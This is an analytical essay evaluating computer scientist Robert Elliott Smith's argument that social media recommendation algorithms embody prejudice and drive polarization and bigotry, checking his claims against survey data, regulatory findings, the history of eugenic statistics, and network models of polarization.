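# Robert Elliott Smith on social media algorithms, polarization and online bigotry

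## Who Robert Elliott Smith is and why Smith calls algorithms prejudiced

Social media platforms use recommendation algorithms, which choose or order what each user sees by predicting how the user will respond. Many critics partly blame these programs for polarization, the division of a public into opposed camps, and for the spread of bigotry online. Robert Elliott Smith, a computer scientist at University College London (UCL), traces both problems to the way the programs represent people. An algorithm reduces a person to a limited set of numbers, and Smith argues that this is already a kind of prejudice, whatever the programmers intended. He made the case in a 2019 book, *Rage Inside the Machine*, and in talks, articles and interviews, most of them from 2017 to 2021.

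Smith grew up in Alabama during school desegregation, when buses took black and white children to schools outside their neighbourhoods so that they would share classrooms. In *Social Media & Partisanship* (2020), an episode of the podcast The Purple Principle, he recalled that the black children had scared him and that real contact with them then had a very positive effect on his life. He mentions in a blog post, *Algorithms and the evolution of graphics (and society)*, that his doctoral supervisor was David Goldberg, who worked on genetic algorithms. These start with a population of rough solutions to a problem, keep the better ones, combine parts of them into new candidates, and repeat. Smith made his career in the same field. He taught engineering at the University of Alabama and ran a research centre at the University of the West of England, according to Digital Catapult (2021), the British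 technology organisation that appointed him head of artificial intelligence in August 2021. He also helped build software that learns fighter-jet manoeuvres and software that detects emotion in financial markets, according to his speaker biography for the WOMADelaide festival, *Big Tech, data ethics and bias in the age of algorithms*.

When the book came out, Smith divided his time between UCL and BOXARR, a software company he had co-founded, according to the description of his 2019 Google talk, *Rage Inside The Machine*. In *A.I.: Airplanes and Interdependencies*, a 2019 blog post about the Boeing 737 Max crashes, Smith explains that BOXARR helps people understand how the parts of complex systems depend on one another, and that in the book he tries to show how far people and algorithms have come to depend on each other.

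*Rage Inside the Machine* is a book for general readers, and an unusual one. Walid Magdy (2022), in *Robert Elliott Smith*, a review for a journal in Smith's own research field, expected a technical book but found a mix of history, linguistics, economics, philosophy and memoir, about four-fifths of it easy for non-experts to follow. The writer Cory Doctorow (2019), in *Rage Inside the Machine*, a review for the website Boing Boing, praised Smith for connecting AI with eugenics, economics and far-right populism. Doctorow took the main charge to be that algorithms push people to simplify their behaviour until it fits the models. Smith commented on the Boing Boing review that he prefers the novelist Neal Stephenson's term "pseudo-intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Both reviews are short and favourable, and neither tries to refute Smith's argument.

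### How an algorithm represents a person

To predict what a user will respond to, a platform needs some record of the user. Facebook's program, in the account given by the magazine Mother Jones, takes in who a person is connected to, what the person has looked at or shared before, and a great many other data points, and from these it determines whether a post appears in that person's feed. The simplest way to do this with arithmetic gives every user a list of numbers, the user's profile, and gives every item a list of the same length. The predicted interest is the dot product of the two lists. Multiply the first number of one by the first number of the other, do the same for each further pair, and add up the results:

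score = (user₁ × item₁) + (user₂ × item₂) + …

As an invented example that is not Smith's, suppose the lists have two places, one for politics and one for sport. A reader has the profile (0.8, 0.2), a political story is (1, 0) and a sports story is (0, 1). The political story scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 and the sports story scores 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the program puts the political story first. A story about public money for a stadium, at (0.5, 0.5), would score 0.5 and rank between them.

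The program sets these numbers itself. In the standard version, it starts with random values for every user and every item and adjusts them repeatedly until the dot products come close to the recorded clicks, likes, shares, comments and viewing time, which the industry calls engagement. The positions in the list therefore have no labels. An engineer who inspects them afterwards may find that one separates politics from sport, or may be unable to tell what it separates. Large platforms use longer lists than this and pass many other signals through neural networks, but they still represent each user as a list of numbers.

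The formula has no term for the reason behind a click. If a campaign volunteer who reads political news for pleasure and a frightened parent who reads the same stories out of dread click alike, they get the same profile, and every story then scores the same for both of them. Smith calls this kind of reduction simplification, and he objects to it on behalf of people in general. In a talk at UNSW Sydney, *Robert Elliott Smith: AI and the bias of machines*, he said that humanity lies in the complexity of a life, "not generalisations, not categorisations".

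Simplification loses detail about people, but any complaint against it has to account for the fact that programs need it to make predictions. A program that treated every reader as wholly distinct could learn nothing about one reader from another, so it would have no basis for predicting how a reader would respond to a story they had not yet seen. To make that prediction, it has to treat people as alike in some respects.

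### From few variables to prejudice

As a doctoral student in 1987, Smith said, he believed that technology has no morals and only its users do. He told The Purple Principle about a blind date that year, when he took a visitor from New York to a bar in Birmingham, Alabama, and described his work on artificial intelligence to her. A stranger who had been listening said "Heil Hitler, pal!" The date ended early, and the visitor told Smith she found him a bit morally confused. By 2020 he thought his earlier view was "slightly irresponsible" where AI was concerned.

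His reason, as he gave it in the same interview, runs roughly like this:

1. To recommend a product or a date, an algorithm must reduce people to a number of variables that a computer can handle.
2. A small number of variables sorts people into simple categories, which may be racial, religious, sexual or political.
3. To be prejudiced is to prejudge, and to prejudge is to simplify and generalize.
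4. So algorithms are prejudiced.

The first step is right, as the dot product shows, but the move from the first to the second is faulty. Smith says algorithms need a "tractable" number of variables, and a sentence later he calls it a "small" number. A tractable number need not be small. What is tractable depends on the computer, and a platform can easily handle hundreds of numbers per person, which is more detail than most people hold in mind about a neighbour. Numbers also don't form categories by themselves. The profile (0.8, 0.2) is one of endlessly many points on a plane, and a category appears only when someone draws a line across the plane and treats everybody on one side alike. Platforms have a motive to draw such lines because advertisers buy audiences, and Smith says in the interview that the sorting is largely for advertising. But that motive comes from the business model, and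 a different business could run the same arithmetic without it.

The argument depends most on its third step, which Smith states in two ways. On his blog in February 2019, he wrote that prejudging *requires* reducing people to categories and quantities. That seems true, since nobody can judge a stranger in advance without relying on some general belief. But his conclusion follows only if simplifying is also enough to count as prejudice. In the 2020 interview he makes it enough by definition, saying that to prejudge simply "means to simplify and generalize". By that definition, a doctor who orders a heart test because of a patient's age is prejudiced, and so is a librarian who guesses that a child would like a picture book. Smith partly acknowledges this when he says algorithms are prejudiced "in that sense", which is weaker than the usual sense of the word.

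People who call a landlord prejudiced also mean that the landlord wrongs someone. The psychologist Gordon Allport gave a well-known account of where the wrong begins in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). He argued that a prejudgment becomes a prejudice when new knowledge cannot change it. By that test, a recommendation profile hardly seems prejudiced, because it changes all the time. If the reader at (0.8, 0.2) starts clicking on sport, the next adjustment raises the second number.

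But the program learns only from responses to what it has shown. If the feed shows only the top-scoring story, the reader never sees the sports story and can't click on it, so its score stays at 0.2 even if the reader would have clicked. A feed that chose stories in proportion to their scores would show sport one time in five and could correct the score from the reader's responses. Whether a profile becomes something like Allport's prejudice therefore depends on how much the platform experiments, which engineers decide. The use of few variables does not by itself produce that prejudice.

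The stakes also matter. A wrong guess about football does the reader almost no harm, but a lender who runs the same sum over an applicant's postcode and shopping habits may refuse a loan to someone who would have repaid it. If postcode tracks race, the refusals may fall mostly on one group even though race is not on the list. So Smith's argument is missing a premise, roughly that the program keeps treating a person as a typical member of a group when better evidence about that person is available, and that the person loses something important as a result. Some uses of algorithms fit that description and many do not, and knowing that an algorithm simplifies is not enough to tell whether a particular use does.

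Smith's position fits this narrower claim better than the slogan does. He told The Purple Principle that AI is useful and can do good things for people if they use it with caution, and the February 2019 post calls the older methods of quantifying people a valuable part of social science under the same condition. He could not say either if he thought simplification was wrong in itself. He seems to believe that methods of this kind slide easily into bigotry, and he relies on history to support that claim.

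### Galton, Spearman and the dominant axis

In the same post, Smith calls the older techniques for simplifying people the "direct ancestors" of those in today's algorithms. In tracing this ancestry, he returns most often to Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who coined "eugenics" in 1883 to mean improving the human population by selective breeding. Galton measured people obsessively, and History Workshop's *Lies, damned lies, and racist statistics* argues that he did so to justify his and his contemporaries' belief in their racial superiority.

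Smith's Big Issue article *Face recognition tech is everywhere but it has prejudices it won't admit to*, from about 2019, discusses two other nineteenth-century figures alongside Galton. Alphonse Bertillon introduced the police mug shot in 1882, along with body measurements for identifying criminals. Cesare Lombroso, an Italian criminologist, claimed to find criminal potential in facial measurements. Smith says today's image-recognition algorithms rely on simplified measures "not unlike" theirs. His evidence against Bertillon is the case of Will West, a black prisoner who arrived at Leavenworth in Kansas in 1903 and found another black man there with the same name and the same measurements. Smith blames the racial biases of the era. The story as he tells it supports only the narrower claim that the system's measurements were too few or too coarse to tell two men apart. To show racial bias,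 he would need to know, for instance, whether such mix-ups happened more often among black prisoners than among white ones. Bertillon is also a poor forerunner of the user profile, because he measured people to tell them apart. Lombroso is a closer match, because he predicted what people would do from features they shared with others.

Smith's best historical example concerns exam results. He says that statisticians learned to treat the marks of many students as a "cloud" of points with one dominant axis, and that the methods behind profiling descend from that analysis. As a simple illustration, marks in mathematics and French can be rescaled so that each subject has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with each student plotted as a point. If students who do well in one subject tend to do well in the other, the cloud stretches along the diagonal. Principal component analysis finds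 the direction in which the cloud is longest. If the correlation between the two subjects is 0.7, the variance is 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 along the diagonal and 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 across it. The long axis therefore accounts for 1.7 of a total variance of 2, or 85 per cent.

An examiner could now replace the two marks with one number, the student's position along the axis, and keep most of the variation. But this loses information about students who lie off the axis. A student who is one standard deviation above average in mathematics and one below in French is at 0, the same position as a student who is average in both.

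Factor analysis goes further with similar data by assuming that a hidden quantity, *g*, helps to produce all the marks. Each mark equals a weight times *g* plus a part specific to that subject, so the correlation between two subjects should equal the product of their weights. Weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for three subjects imply correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Four subjects have six correlations but only four weights to account for them, so the data may not fit the theory. The longest axis of a cloud of data points only describes the cloud's shape, and finding one does not prove that a single cause produced it.

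The psychologist Charles Spearman made the bolder claim in 1904, based partly on schoolchildren's marks, and called the hidden quantity general intelligence. But Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that many small, independent abilities, overlapping from one test to the next, would produce the same pattern of correlations. Either explanation fit the mathematics, and Spearman chose the single scale. David Wechsler, whose intelligence tests became the most widely used, instead thought of intelligence as a constellation of abilities, according to the magazine Cabinet (2009).

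This branch of the family tree is well supported. *On Charles Spearman's 1904 work*, a set of notes on the paper, treats it as the first work of factor analysis and names Galton's 1888 idea of "co-relation" as a strong influence. Karl Pearson, who described principal components in 1901, was a follower of Galton and a eugenicist. Clayton (2020), in *How Eugenics Shaped Statistics*, describes UCL, Smith's university, as an epicentre of the eugenics movement in the early twentieth century because of its ties to Galton, Pearson and the statistician Ronald Fisher. *RA Fisher and the science of hatred* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, goes further, saying that racism was for statistics "not just a side hustle but the main gig". It quotes the historian Richard J. Evans, who points out that Fisher headed UCL's Department of Eugenics and edited the journal *Annals of Eugenics* from 1934.

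The recommendation algorithm is also connected to that work by technique, because fitting short lists of numbers to a huge table of users and items is closely related to finding the long axes of a cloud of points. But eugenics is only one of the algorithm's sources. Astronomers were fitting curves by least squares decades before Galton did anything with statistics, and in an earlier blog post Smith himself traces the algorithm's history back to Gerolamo Cardano, who worked out the odds of gambling games in the sixteenth century.

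The numbers also have different uses. Spearman's axis ranks people from less to more intelligent, and a eugenicist could go straight from that ranking to a view about who should have children. The dot product ranks stories for one reader, and nothing in the scores makes a reader at (0.8, 0.2) better or worse than one at (0.2, 0.8). Lenders and some employers do rank people by their scores, so Smith's history applies much more directly to them than to a news feed.

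### What an origin in eugenics can show

Condemning an idea merely for its origin is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. A correlation coefficient has the same value whoever computes it, and researchers trying to expose racial discrimination use the coefficient that Galton's circle developed. For this reason, *How statistical is eugenics?*, an essay based on a talk to genomics researchers, separates the question of how statistical eugenics was from the question of how eugenic statistics still is. Its answer to the first is "very", because many of the basic statistical tools were developed to make eugenic arguments look scientific. It gives no definitive answer to the second.

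Origins can still count as weaker evidence, because they suggest where to look. People who wanted to rank human beings had good reason to favour methods that yield a single scale, so anyone who meets a single scale today can fairly ask whether it fits the data or is used out of habit. If it is used out of habit, the objection is to a present assumption and would stand whatever Galton's motives were. The techniques also have a track record. Smith says that they have "often drifted" into supporting prejudice, and the careers of Galton, Pearson and Fisher support this for the early decades. Judging how strong the tendency is would require comparing those cases with uses that did not drift, in crop trials or medicine for example, and Smith does not count these.

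Smith's own field, genetic algorithms, is an awkward test case for the argument from ancestry because it borrows from Darwin's theory of selection, as eugenicists did. Doctorow notes in his review that such algorithms have revived talk about the survival of the fittest. Smith kept using them but drew the opposite lesson. As he explains Goldberg's work, selection has to be balanced with mixing, the step that combines parts of different solutions. Smith redrew Goldberg's chart of that balance for *Rage Inside the Machine* and applied it to society, arguing that people need to mix their ideas to balance the strict, quantitative selection that algorithms perform. Goldberg had derived the chart's boundaries mathematically and confirmed them by running thousands of genetic algorithms on optimisation problems. The chart is only an analogy when applied to societies, and showing that it holds there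 would take evidence about people.

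## How Smith links profiling to polarization and bigotry

Smith gave most of his account of how profiling divides people on The Purple Principle in August 2020. He said platforms sort users into categories, largely to sell advertising, and use the same sorting to choose their news, which aggravates their emotions. Users respond with likes and shares, which are yes-or-no acts, and gradually simplify themselves to match the media they get. Their responses sharpen the sorting, and political operators then exploit the result. Smith uses the term "information segregation" for different groups getting different news and messages. In a blog post from about 2018, he argued that showing people different information about the world also divides their views of it.

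### From advertising categories to different news

Advertisers on Facebook can choose an audience in two main ways. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), Britain's data protection regulator, investigated a Canadian firm that placed political advertisements and told Parliament that it had used both. For some campaigns, the firm picked users by age, location, gender and interests. For others, it gave Facebook a list of people and had the platform find a "lookalike audience" of users who resembled them. Both methods treat a person as a member of a type, as Smith says. But they decide who gets an advertisement, whereas a story's place in the feed depends on its predicted score. Ad targeting and feed ranking can draw on the same record of behaviour, so Smith has some reason to connect them.

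Smith has cited a Pew study about race as evidence that groups get different information. He probably means Pew Research Center's *Social Media Conversations About Race* (2016). In that study, 68 per cent of black social media users said that at least some of the posts they saw were about race or race relations, compared with 54 per cent of Hispanic users and 35 per cent of white users. Pew asked about posts in general, not news specifically, and the answers depend on what people noticed and remembered.

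Pew presented the gap without blaming algorithms. It also reported that 28 per cent of black users said at least some of their own posts were about race, against 8 per cent of white users. Michigan Public's news story about the study, *On Social Media, As In Life, White People Are Way Less Likely* (2016), drew a parallel with offline conversation in its headline. But Pew's figures suggest that how often users talk about race explains little of the gap. Among people who often or sometimes talk about race, 72 per cent of black users and 41 per cent of white users saw at least some posts on it. Among those who rarely or never do, the figures were 55 and 23 per cent. The gap is 31 points in the first group and 32 in the second, almost the same as the 33 points overall.

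Friendships could explain more of the gap, because people tend to connect with others like themselves, a tendency sociologists call homophily. Suppose, for illustration, that seven in ten of a black user's contacts are black and the rest white, while nine in ten of a white user's contacts are white and the rest black. On Pew's posting figures, about 22 per cent of the black user's contacts would post about race at least some of the time (0.7 × 28 + 0.3 × 8), against 10 per cent of the white user's (0.1 × 28 + 0.9 × 8). A feed that showed every post in chronological order would then contain a gap much like the one Pew found. So the study supports Smith's claim that groups see different things, but it can't show that a recommendation algorithm caused the difference.

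Smith also told The Purple Principle he believed that half of Americans got their news "entirely from Facebook" during the 2016 election. That estimate is far too high. He may have been thinking of the 44 per cent of US adults who *ever* got news there, a figure reported by Gottfried and Shearer (2016) in *News Use Across Social Media Platforms 2016*, from a survey of 4,654 people early that year. Only 18 per cent of adults often got news from any social networking site. Among Facebook's news users, 39 per cent also often watched local television news, and 33 per cent often used news websites or apps. Pew Research Center's *Trump, Clinton Voters Divided in Their Main Source for Election News*, based on a survey in the weeks after the vote, found that 54 per cent of voters got most of their campaign news from television, while 8 per cent named Facebook as their main source.

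Of the people who got news on Facebook, 62 per cent mostly came across online news while doing something else. They were not looking for a particular story or outlet, so the ranking of the feed probably mattered more to what they read. Smith could defend that claim, but he goes further and says the feeds caused "very drastic shifts" in people's behaviour, which figures on where people get news can't establish.

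### One round of feedback

The loop between the profile and the user's responses is the part of the chain that could make a small difference grow. If the earlier reader's profile, (0.8, 0.2) for politics and sport, is exactly right, the reader likes eight in ten of the political stories on the screen and two in ten of the sports stories. The updating rule here is invented for illustration.

The feed has room for 100 stories and divides it in proportion to the profile, so it shows 80 political stories and 20 sports stories. The reader likes 64 of the political ones and 4 of the sports ones, 68 in all. If the program now sets the profile to each subject's share of the likes, it gets

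politics: 64 ÷ 68 = 0.94
sport: 4 ÷ 68 = 0.06

The reader's tastes have not changed, but the profile has narrowed to (0.94, 0.06). The next feed has 94 political stories and 6 sports stories, and another round of the same rule gives about (0.98, 0.02). The ratio of politics to sport has risen from 4:1 to 16:1 to 64:1.

Politics collects more likes both because the reader prefers it and because the feed showed four times as much of it, so the program counts the preference twice. If the program divided the likes by the number of stories shown, it would get 64 ÷ 80 = 0.8 and 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2, and the profile would stay the same. Programs that learn only from stories the user has seen do roughly this, while profiles are more likely to drift in programs that treat unseen stories as ignored. A profile can therefore narrow without any change in the person, depending on how the program is built.

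Even with careful engineering, the profile would narrow if the reader changed. Someone who sees little sport might stop following it and like one sports story in ten instead of two. The program would then be right to lower its number for sport. Smith's argument here depends on his idea that people simplify themselves, and he has little evidence for it. He points out that liking and sharing are "very binary operations" and that people often share an article after reading only the headline. A binary button limits what a person can express, but the person's opinion may stay as complicated as before. The platform also has more information than a single like. It can calculate a rate from 64 likes on 80 stories, and it can use comments and viewing time.

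In a blog post criticising a BBC video about phone addiction, Smith objects to treating people as machines that anyone can manipulate, because "that's just not true". A few lines later he says that society treats people like automata, "so we act like automata". These remarks are in tension, but they fit together if he means that people are complex but behave simply in surroundings that reward simple behaviour. Finding out how strong this effect is would require measuring people's opinions before and after they spent time in such surroundings.

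A reader whose profile narrows from sport towards politics may still get political stories from every side, so this narrowing is not yet polarization. For polarization, the two numbers would have to stand for something like left-wing and right-wing news, though the arithmetic would be the same.

### The crowd and the experts

Smith thinks AI that learns from what users do suits populism, because the advice implicit in both is "don't trust the experts, trust the average common man". He contrasts today's AI with the expert systems of the late 1960s to the 1980s, whose programmers tried to turn specialists' knowledge into explicit rules. Extracting that knowledge proved hard and extremely expensive. Today's statistical methods instead use data about ordinary behaviour, which users mostly provide for free.

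Smith is persuasive about the harms, but the political half of his claim rests on a resemblance. A feed that gives equal weight to a doctor's like and a stranger's like ignores expertise in one sense, but it would still promote doctors if users liked what doctors wrote. A personalized feed also doesn't give anyone the average person's view, because it predicts each user's responses from those of people with similar profiles. Two readers with opposite profiles therefore see what different groups like, which fits Smith's worry about separate audiences better than his worry about the average man. Populists may benefit from this, but so might any movement with enthusiastic followers, and Smith doesn't compare them in the interview.

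### Many opinions with walls between them

Smith distinguishes diversity, the variety of opinions in circulation, from mixing, the extent to which those opinions share an audience. A town with a left-wing newspaper and a right-wing one has the same diversity whether every household takes both or half the households take each, but the audiences mix only if households take both. Smith's own example is American cable television. He says MSNBC and Fox News are entirely different, but "they don't mix their audiences", and that the walls between such opinions are impenetrable.

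Pew Research Center found much the same division in 2016. Fox News was the main source of election news for 40 per cent of Trump voters and 3 per cent of Clinton voters, and MSNBC for 9 per cent of Clinton voters and 1 per cent of Trump voters. This supports Smith's description but fits poorly with his explanation, because viewers chose these channels without a recommendation algorithm. Facebook was the main source for 8 per cent of Clinton voters and 7 per cent of Trump voters, so its audience was more mixed by this measure, but Pew added that even on the same platform the two groups probably saw quite different outlets in their feeds.

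Smith uses segregated Alabama to illustrate how such walls affect people. He told The Purple Principle that when you divide people, "they'll only interact by screaming at one another in the ...". He contrasts this with the school busing that eased his own fear of black children. When white children were bullying him, a black classmate told him that if he didn't hold his head up, he would be beaten down his whole life. Smith calls that moment one of the most influential things that ever happened to him.

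Smith's story has limits as an analogy for social media. Law and violence enforced segregation in Alabama, while a Facebook user can open another website. More importantly, Smith changed because a classmate spoke to him kindly, and a feed with more varied news would not have supplied that. Smith says in the same interview that communication becomes more dangerous the further it gets from face to face. His story is good evidence that personal contact can weaken a prejudice, at least in one case, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if Fox News viewers got some MSNBC stories in their feeds.

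### Political actors who exploit the division

Smith's main example of exploitation is Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that sold voter profiling to American campaigns. In 2014 it worked with Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University whose app paid Americans a few dollars to answer a survey and hand over Facebook data. The US Federal Trade Commission ruled against the company in 2019. According to Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission*, the app collected each participant's Facebook ID, gender, birth date, location, list of friends and likes of public pages. It also collected names and most of the same data from participants' friends, who had no direct dealings with the app. About 250,000 to 270,000 people used the app, which reached 50 to 65 million of their friends. It had told participants that it would not download their names or any other identifying information.

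Kogan used the participants' survey answers to work out which likes went with which personality traits. He could then score the participants' friends, who had not taken the survey, from their likes alone. The scores covered five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and Kogan generally wanted at least ten likes before he trusted a score. The project then matched the scores to voter records. Reducing a voter to a few numbers is much like the simplification Smith describes.

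The podcast's host said the company had obtained the data of 80 million Americans. The ICO's upper estimate is 87 million people worldwide, and it says the data Kogan shared with the company eventually covered about 30 million US voters.

Official inquiries found much less about the effect on elections. The ICO judged that the company mostly used standard methods and free software. Its models had some success with people whose data had been used to train them, but were probably much less accurate on anyone else, and some of its own staff were sceptical. The ICO understood that campaigns had used at least some of the shared data and suspected that this included the 2016 presidential election, but it could not determine which data went into which part of a campaign. It found no involvement in Britain's EU referendum campaign beyond some initial enquiries. The Federal Trade Commission ruled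 on deception and did not need to decide whether the targeting changed votes. The Information Commissioner wrote in an earlier report that "we may never know" whether it did, a remark that appears in *ICO Report on its Investigation into the Use of Data Analytics* (2018), a notice from the technology-law society SCL. The case strongly supports the claim that political firms turn likes into profiles, but it can only illustrate the claim that those profiles divided voters.

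Smith's other example of exploitation is the Conservative Party's misleading Facebook advertising in the British general election of 2019. The usually cited figure comes from *Thousands of misleading Conservative ads side step scrutiny thanks to Facebook policy*, by First Draft, a non-profit that worked with journalists on misinformation. First Draft downloaded 6,749 Conservative advertisements from 1 to 4 December and found that 5,952, or 88 per cent, featured claims that the fact-checking charity Full Fact had already labelled misleading. Most of these promoted a promise of 40 new hospitals, when the government had announced plans for six. Some only linked to a page containing the misleading claim.

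First Draft initially found no such claims in Labour's advertisements, then discovered that its data was incomplete and corrected the figure to 7 out of 104. Four days are also a small sample of a campaign, and Channel 4's *88 per cent of Tory ads are deemed misleading* concluded that they do not allow a fair comparison between the parties. Full Fact's *The facts behind Labour and Conservative Facebook ads in this election* (2019) warned that nobody could objectively count the false claims in all the thousands of advertisements. The number of advertisements is also a poor guide to how many people saw them. In the week to 3 December, the Conservatives spent a little over £50,000 on almost 7,000 advertisements, or roughly £7 each, while Full Fact found that Labour had spent over £20,000 on a single one.

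The missing information about targeting matters more for Smith's argument. Facebook did not publish whom each advertisement was aimed at, so First Draft could not tell whether different groups got different messages. The commentator Christopher Snowdon wrote in The Spectator that the party was running only about 30 different advertisements, with copies for each constituency. If so, the party was making much the same claims across the country, which is closer to broadcasting than to information segregation.

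When the host of The Purple Principle asked Smith how much prejudice and polarization came from a flawed system and how much from bad actors manipulating it, he answered, "It's really hard to say." He thinks that talking through algorithmic media made Cambridge Analytica possible, and that once people notice polarization they can start to manipulate it, so that polarization and manipulation reinforce each other. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi raise a similar difficulty in *Bias, Skew and Search Engines Suffice to Explain Online Toxicity*, where they write that the effects of machine learning are not easy to tell apart from leanings that users already had. A hateful post may spread widely because it was ranked highly, because someone organised a campaign to spread it, or because many people wanted to read it, and the number of shares would not distinguish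 between these causes.

### From divided information to bigotry

This last link has the least support. Nobody in these examples measured how people felt about another group before and after their information changed. Pew counted what users said they saw, and the misleading advertisements were about hospitals, nurses and taxes.

Smith also conflates several kinds of division when he links profiling to polarization and bigotry. One-sided news might push people further apart on taxation, which is issue polarization, or make them dislike the other party's voters, which is affective polarization. Bigotry, meaning hostility to people for their race, religion or sex, differs from both, since people can be strongly partisan without being racist, or racist even if they read widely.

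Smith expects bigotry because he thinks people grow inflexible when they are isolated among others who believe the same story. Allport's test helps explain this, since a feed could keep out new knowledge that might correct a prejudgment. But the hostile belief has to exist first, so on this reading information segregation preserves bigotry more than it creates it. Smith was already afraid of black children before busing began, because of what he calls a very racist background, and separation had kept him from finding out that he was wrong.

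He also says in the 2020 interview that Facebook "really does broadcast hate speech", which would spread bigotry through what people see rather than through what the feed keeps from them. Reducing one of these effects could increase the other, because a feed that mixed its audiences more thoroughly might show a hateful post to people who would otherwise never have seen it.

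## What models and experiments show about feeds and polarization

Smith has also helped develop a mathematical model of polarization. In *A minimalistic model of bias, polarization and misinformation in social networks*, Sikder, Smith and colleagues (2020) worked out what happens to beliefs in a network where most people accept all the information they receive and a minority reject what they don't want to hear. Smith wrote on his blog that this was the work on social media he had mentioned in *Rage Inside the Machine*. He said it shows that polarization is "a natural dynamic" of social media and that algorithms can manipulate it.

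### A biased minority in a network

In the model, simulated people called agents each judge whether a statement such as "global warming is happening" is true. Each agent starts with one piece of evidence, which has a probability *p*, slightly above one half, of being correct. In each round, all agents copy all their evidence to their neighbours. Each agent then believes whichever side most of its evidence supports.

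Unbiased agents accept everything. If such an agent has *k* neighbours, the share of its evidence that supports the statement becomes an average:

new share = (own share + sum of the neighbours' shares) ÷ (*k* + 1)

For example, an agent at 0.4 with three neighbours at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 moves to 2.4 ÷ 4 = 0.6 and changes its mind. If all agents are unbiased, repeated averaging brings them all to the share in the original evidence.

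Sikder and colleagues then make a fraction *f* of the agents biased. When a biased agent receives evidence against its current belief, with probability *q* it replaces that evidence with supporting evidence and passes the replacement on. If *q* is 0.5, a biased believer that receives six pieces of evidence for the statement and four against ends up, on average, with eight for and two against. It can still change its mind if enough contrary evidence gets through.

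In the long run, the split between the two camps of biased agents determines the outcome for everybody, and the evidence that the unbiased agents started with has no effect. If *q* is above one half, biased agents generally keep their first belief, so the outcome depends on a few random draws instead of the evidence of the whole network. With 1,000 agents, all unbiased, and *p* at 0.53, the formula gives about a 3 per cent chance that most of the evidence ends up false. If 50 of the 1,000 are biased, the chance rises to about one in three.

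Milder bias can do more damage than stronger bias. When *q* is 0.25, both kinds of evidence survive only if between one third and two thirds of the biased agents start on the true side. Outside that range, the larger camp converts the smaller one, whose evidence disappears. Stronger bias prevents this but leaves the network divided.

Sikder and colleagues measure polarization as the share of agents on the minority side. Among unbiased agents, it depends on how much their evidence varies from one agent to the next. If *m* is the average share of evidence for the truth, then in a large network

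variance ≈ *f* × *q*² × *m* × (1 − *m*) ÷ *k*

Increasing the number of biased agents or the strength of their bias raises the variance, while adding neighbours reduces it, because evidence can then travel around the biased agents. With *f* at 0.4, *q* at 1 and *m* at 0.55, about 33 per cent of unbiased agents hold the minority view when every agent has 8 neighbours, and about 18 per cent when every agent has 32. Echo chambers form where biased agents completely surround a group of unbiased ones, much like the walls between audiences that Smith describes.

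The model has no ranking algorithm. Agents have no profiles, nobody predicts their engagement, and their neighbours send them everything. Sikder and colleagues say that *q* can represent either people who ignore unwelcome news or a personalized feed that filters it out. The equations are the same in both cases, so they can't show how much of the division an algorithm causes. The model therefore supports Smith's claim that networks can polarize by themselves, provided that some people reject unwelcome evidence. The manipulation by algorithms that he describes is only one possible interpretation of *q*. The model also produces polarization without anyone simplifying people into categories, so such simplification isn't necessary for polarization.

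In an earlier blog post, written when Facebook changed its terms in 2018, Smith mentioned unpublished work led by one of his students. He said its mathematical models implied that the best way to fight echo chambers was to share more diverse information with everyone. This was probably the same project, since the subject matches and a preprint of the paper, *When facts fail* (2018), appeared that August, but Smith named neither the student nor the paper. He used the work to urge readers to deny Facebook their personal data, although nothing in the published model represents personal data.

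### The test on American counties

Sikder and colleagues compared the model with 2016 data from more than 2,900 US counties. They measured connectivity by the share of residents who discussed global warming with friends and family. Holding discussion constant, they used broadband access as a proxy for bias. The outcome was the share of residents who believed that global warming is happening.

The supplement to *When facts fail* reports that one more unit of broadband was associated with 3.74 points more discussion, and each point of discussion with 1.06 points more correct belief, a gain of about 3.95 points through discussion. With discussion held constant, the same unit of broadband was associated with 2.40 points less correct belief, leaving a net gain of 1.55 points. People who already believe in global warming may talk about it more, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only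 the differences in discussion that they could predict from the strength of community life, and found a net gain of 1.03 points.

So counties with more broadband were more accurate overall, which hardly suggests that going online misleads people. The negative part of the effect fits the model, but it is what remains after the researchers account for discussion and a few facts such as income and education. They attribute it to filter bubbles and to people's own choice of news without separating the two, and it could also reflect other differences between counties. The size of the effect is also doubtful, because the supplement treats a unit of broadband as one percentage point, which would mean that ten points more broadband goes with 37 points more discussion. The true unit may be one of the wide bands in which the American regulator publishes county figures.

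### Groups that separate without personalization

Törnberg (2026), in *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity*, produces division from even simpler behaviour. He distributes 2,000 agents, each with one of two fixed opinions, at random over 20 communities. An agent meets ten random members of its community and moves to another randomly chosen community if too few of them agree with it. Even when agents leave only if at least nine of the ten disagree with them, the communities become almost completely one-sided within 50 rounds.

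The process starts when, by chance, at most one of ten people agrees with an agent and the agent leaves. In an evenly mixed community, the probability of this is 11 in 1,024, or about 1 per cent. Each departure makes the leaver's side slightly smaller, so the others on that side become more likely to leave. If agents leave only when nobody agrees with them, the probability falls to 1 in 1,024, which is too low to set off the cascade in the time Törnberg allows.

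When he adds personalization by making some of the ten contacts certain to agree, the communities stay more mixed. If one contact is certain to agree, an agent leaves only when the other nine all disagree, which happens 1 time in 512. If two are certain to agree, nobody ever leaves. This result depends heavily on the set-up, because the communities can divide only when agents leave, and personalization prevents that. Opinions in the model never change, so a one-sided feed cannot harden them.

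To check whether misfits leave, Törnberg analysed comments from 2008 to 2015 on r/MensRights, a Reddit forum. Among the quarter of users whose language was furthest from the forum's average, 20 per cent stopped posting for at least six months, against 13.5 per cent of the quarter whose language was closest. He notes that they may have left for reasons unrelated to disagreement. In his 2025 preprint, *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences*, Törnberg also thought such cascades unlikely on X or on Facebook, the platform Smith discusses most, because unfollowing one person there doesn't leave anyone else more isolated.

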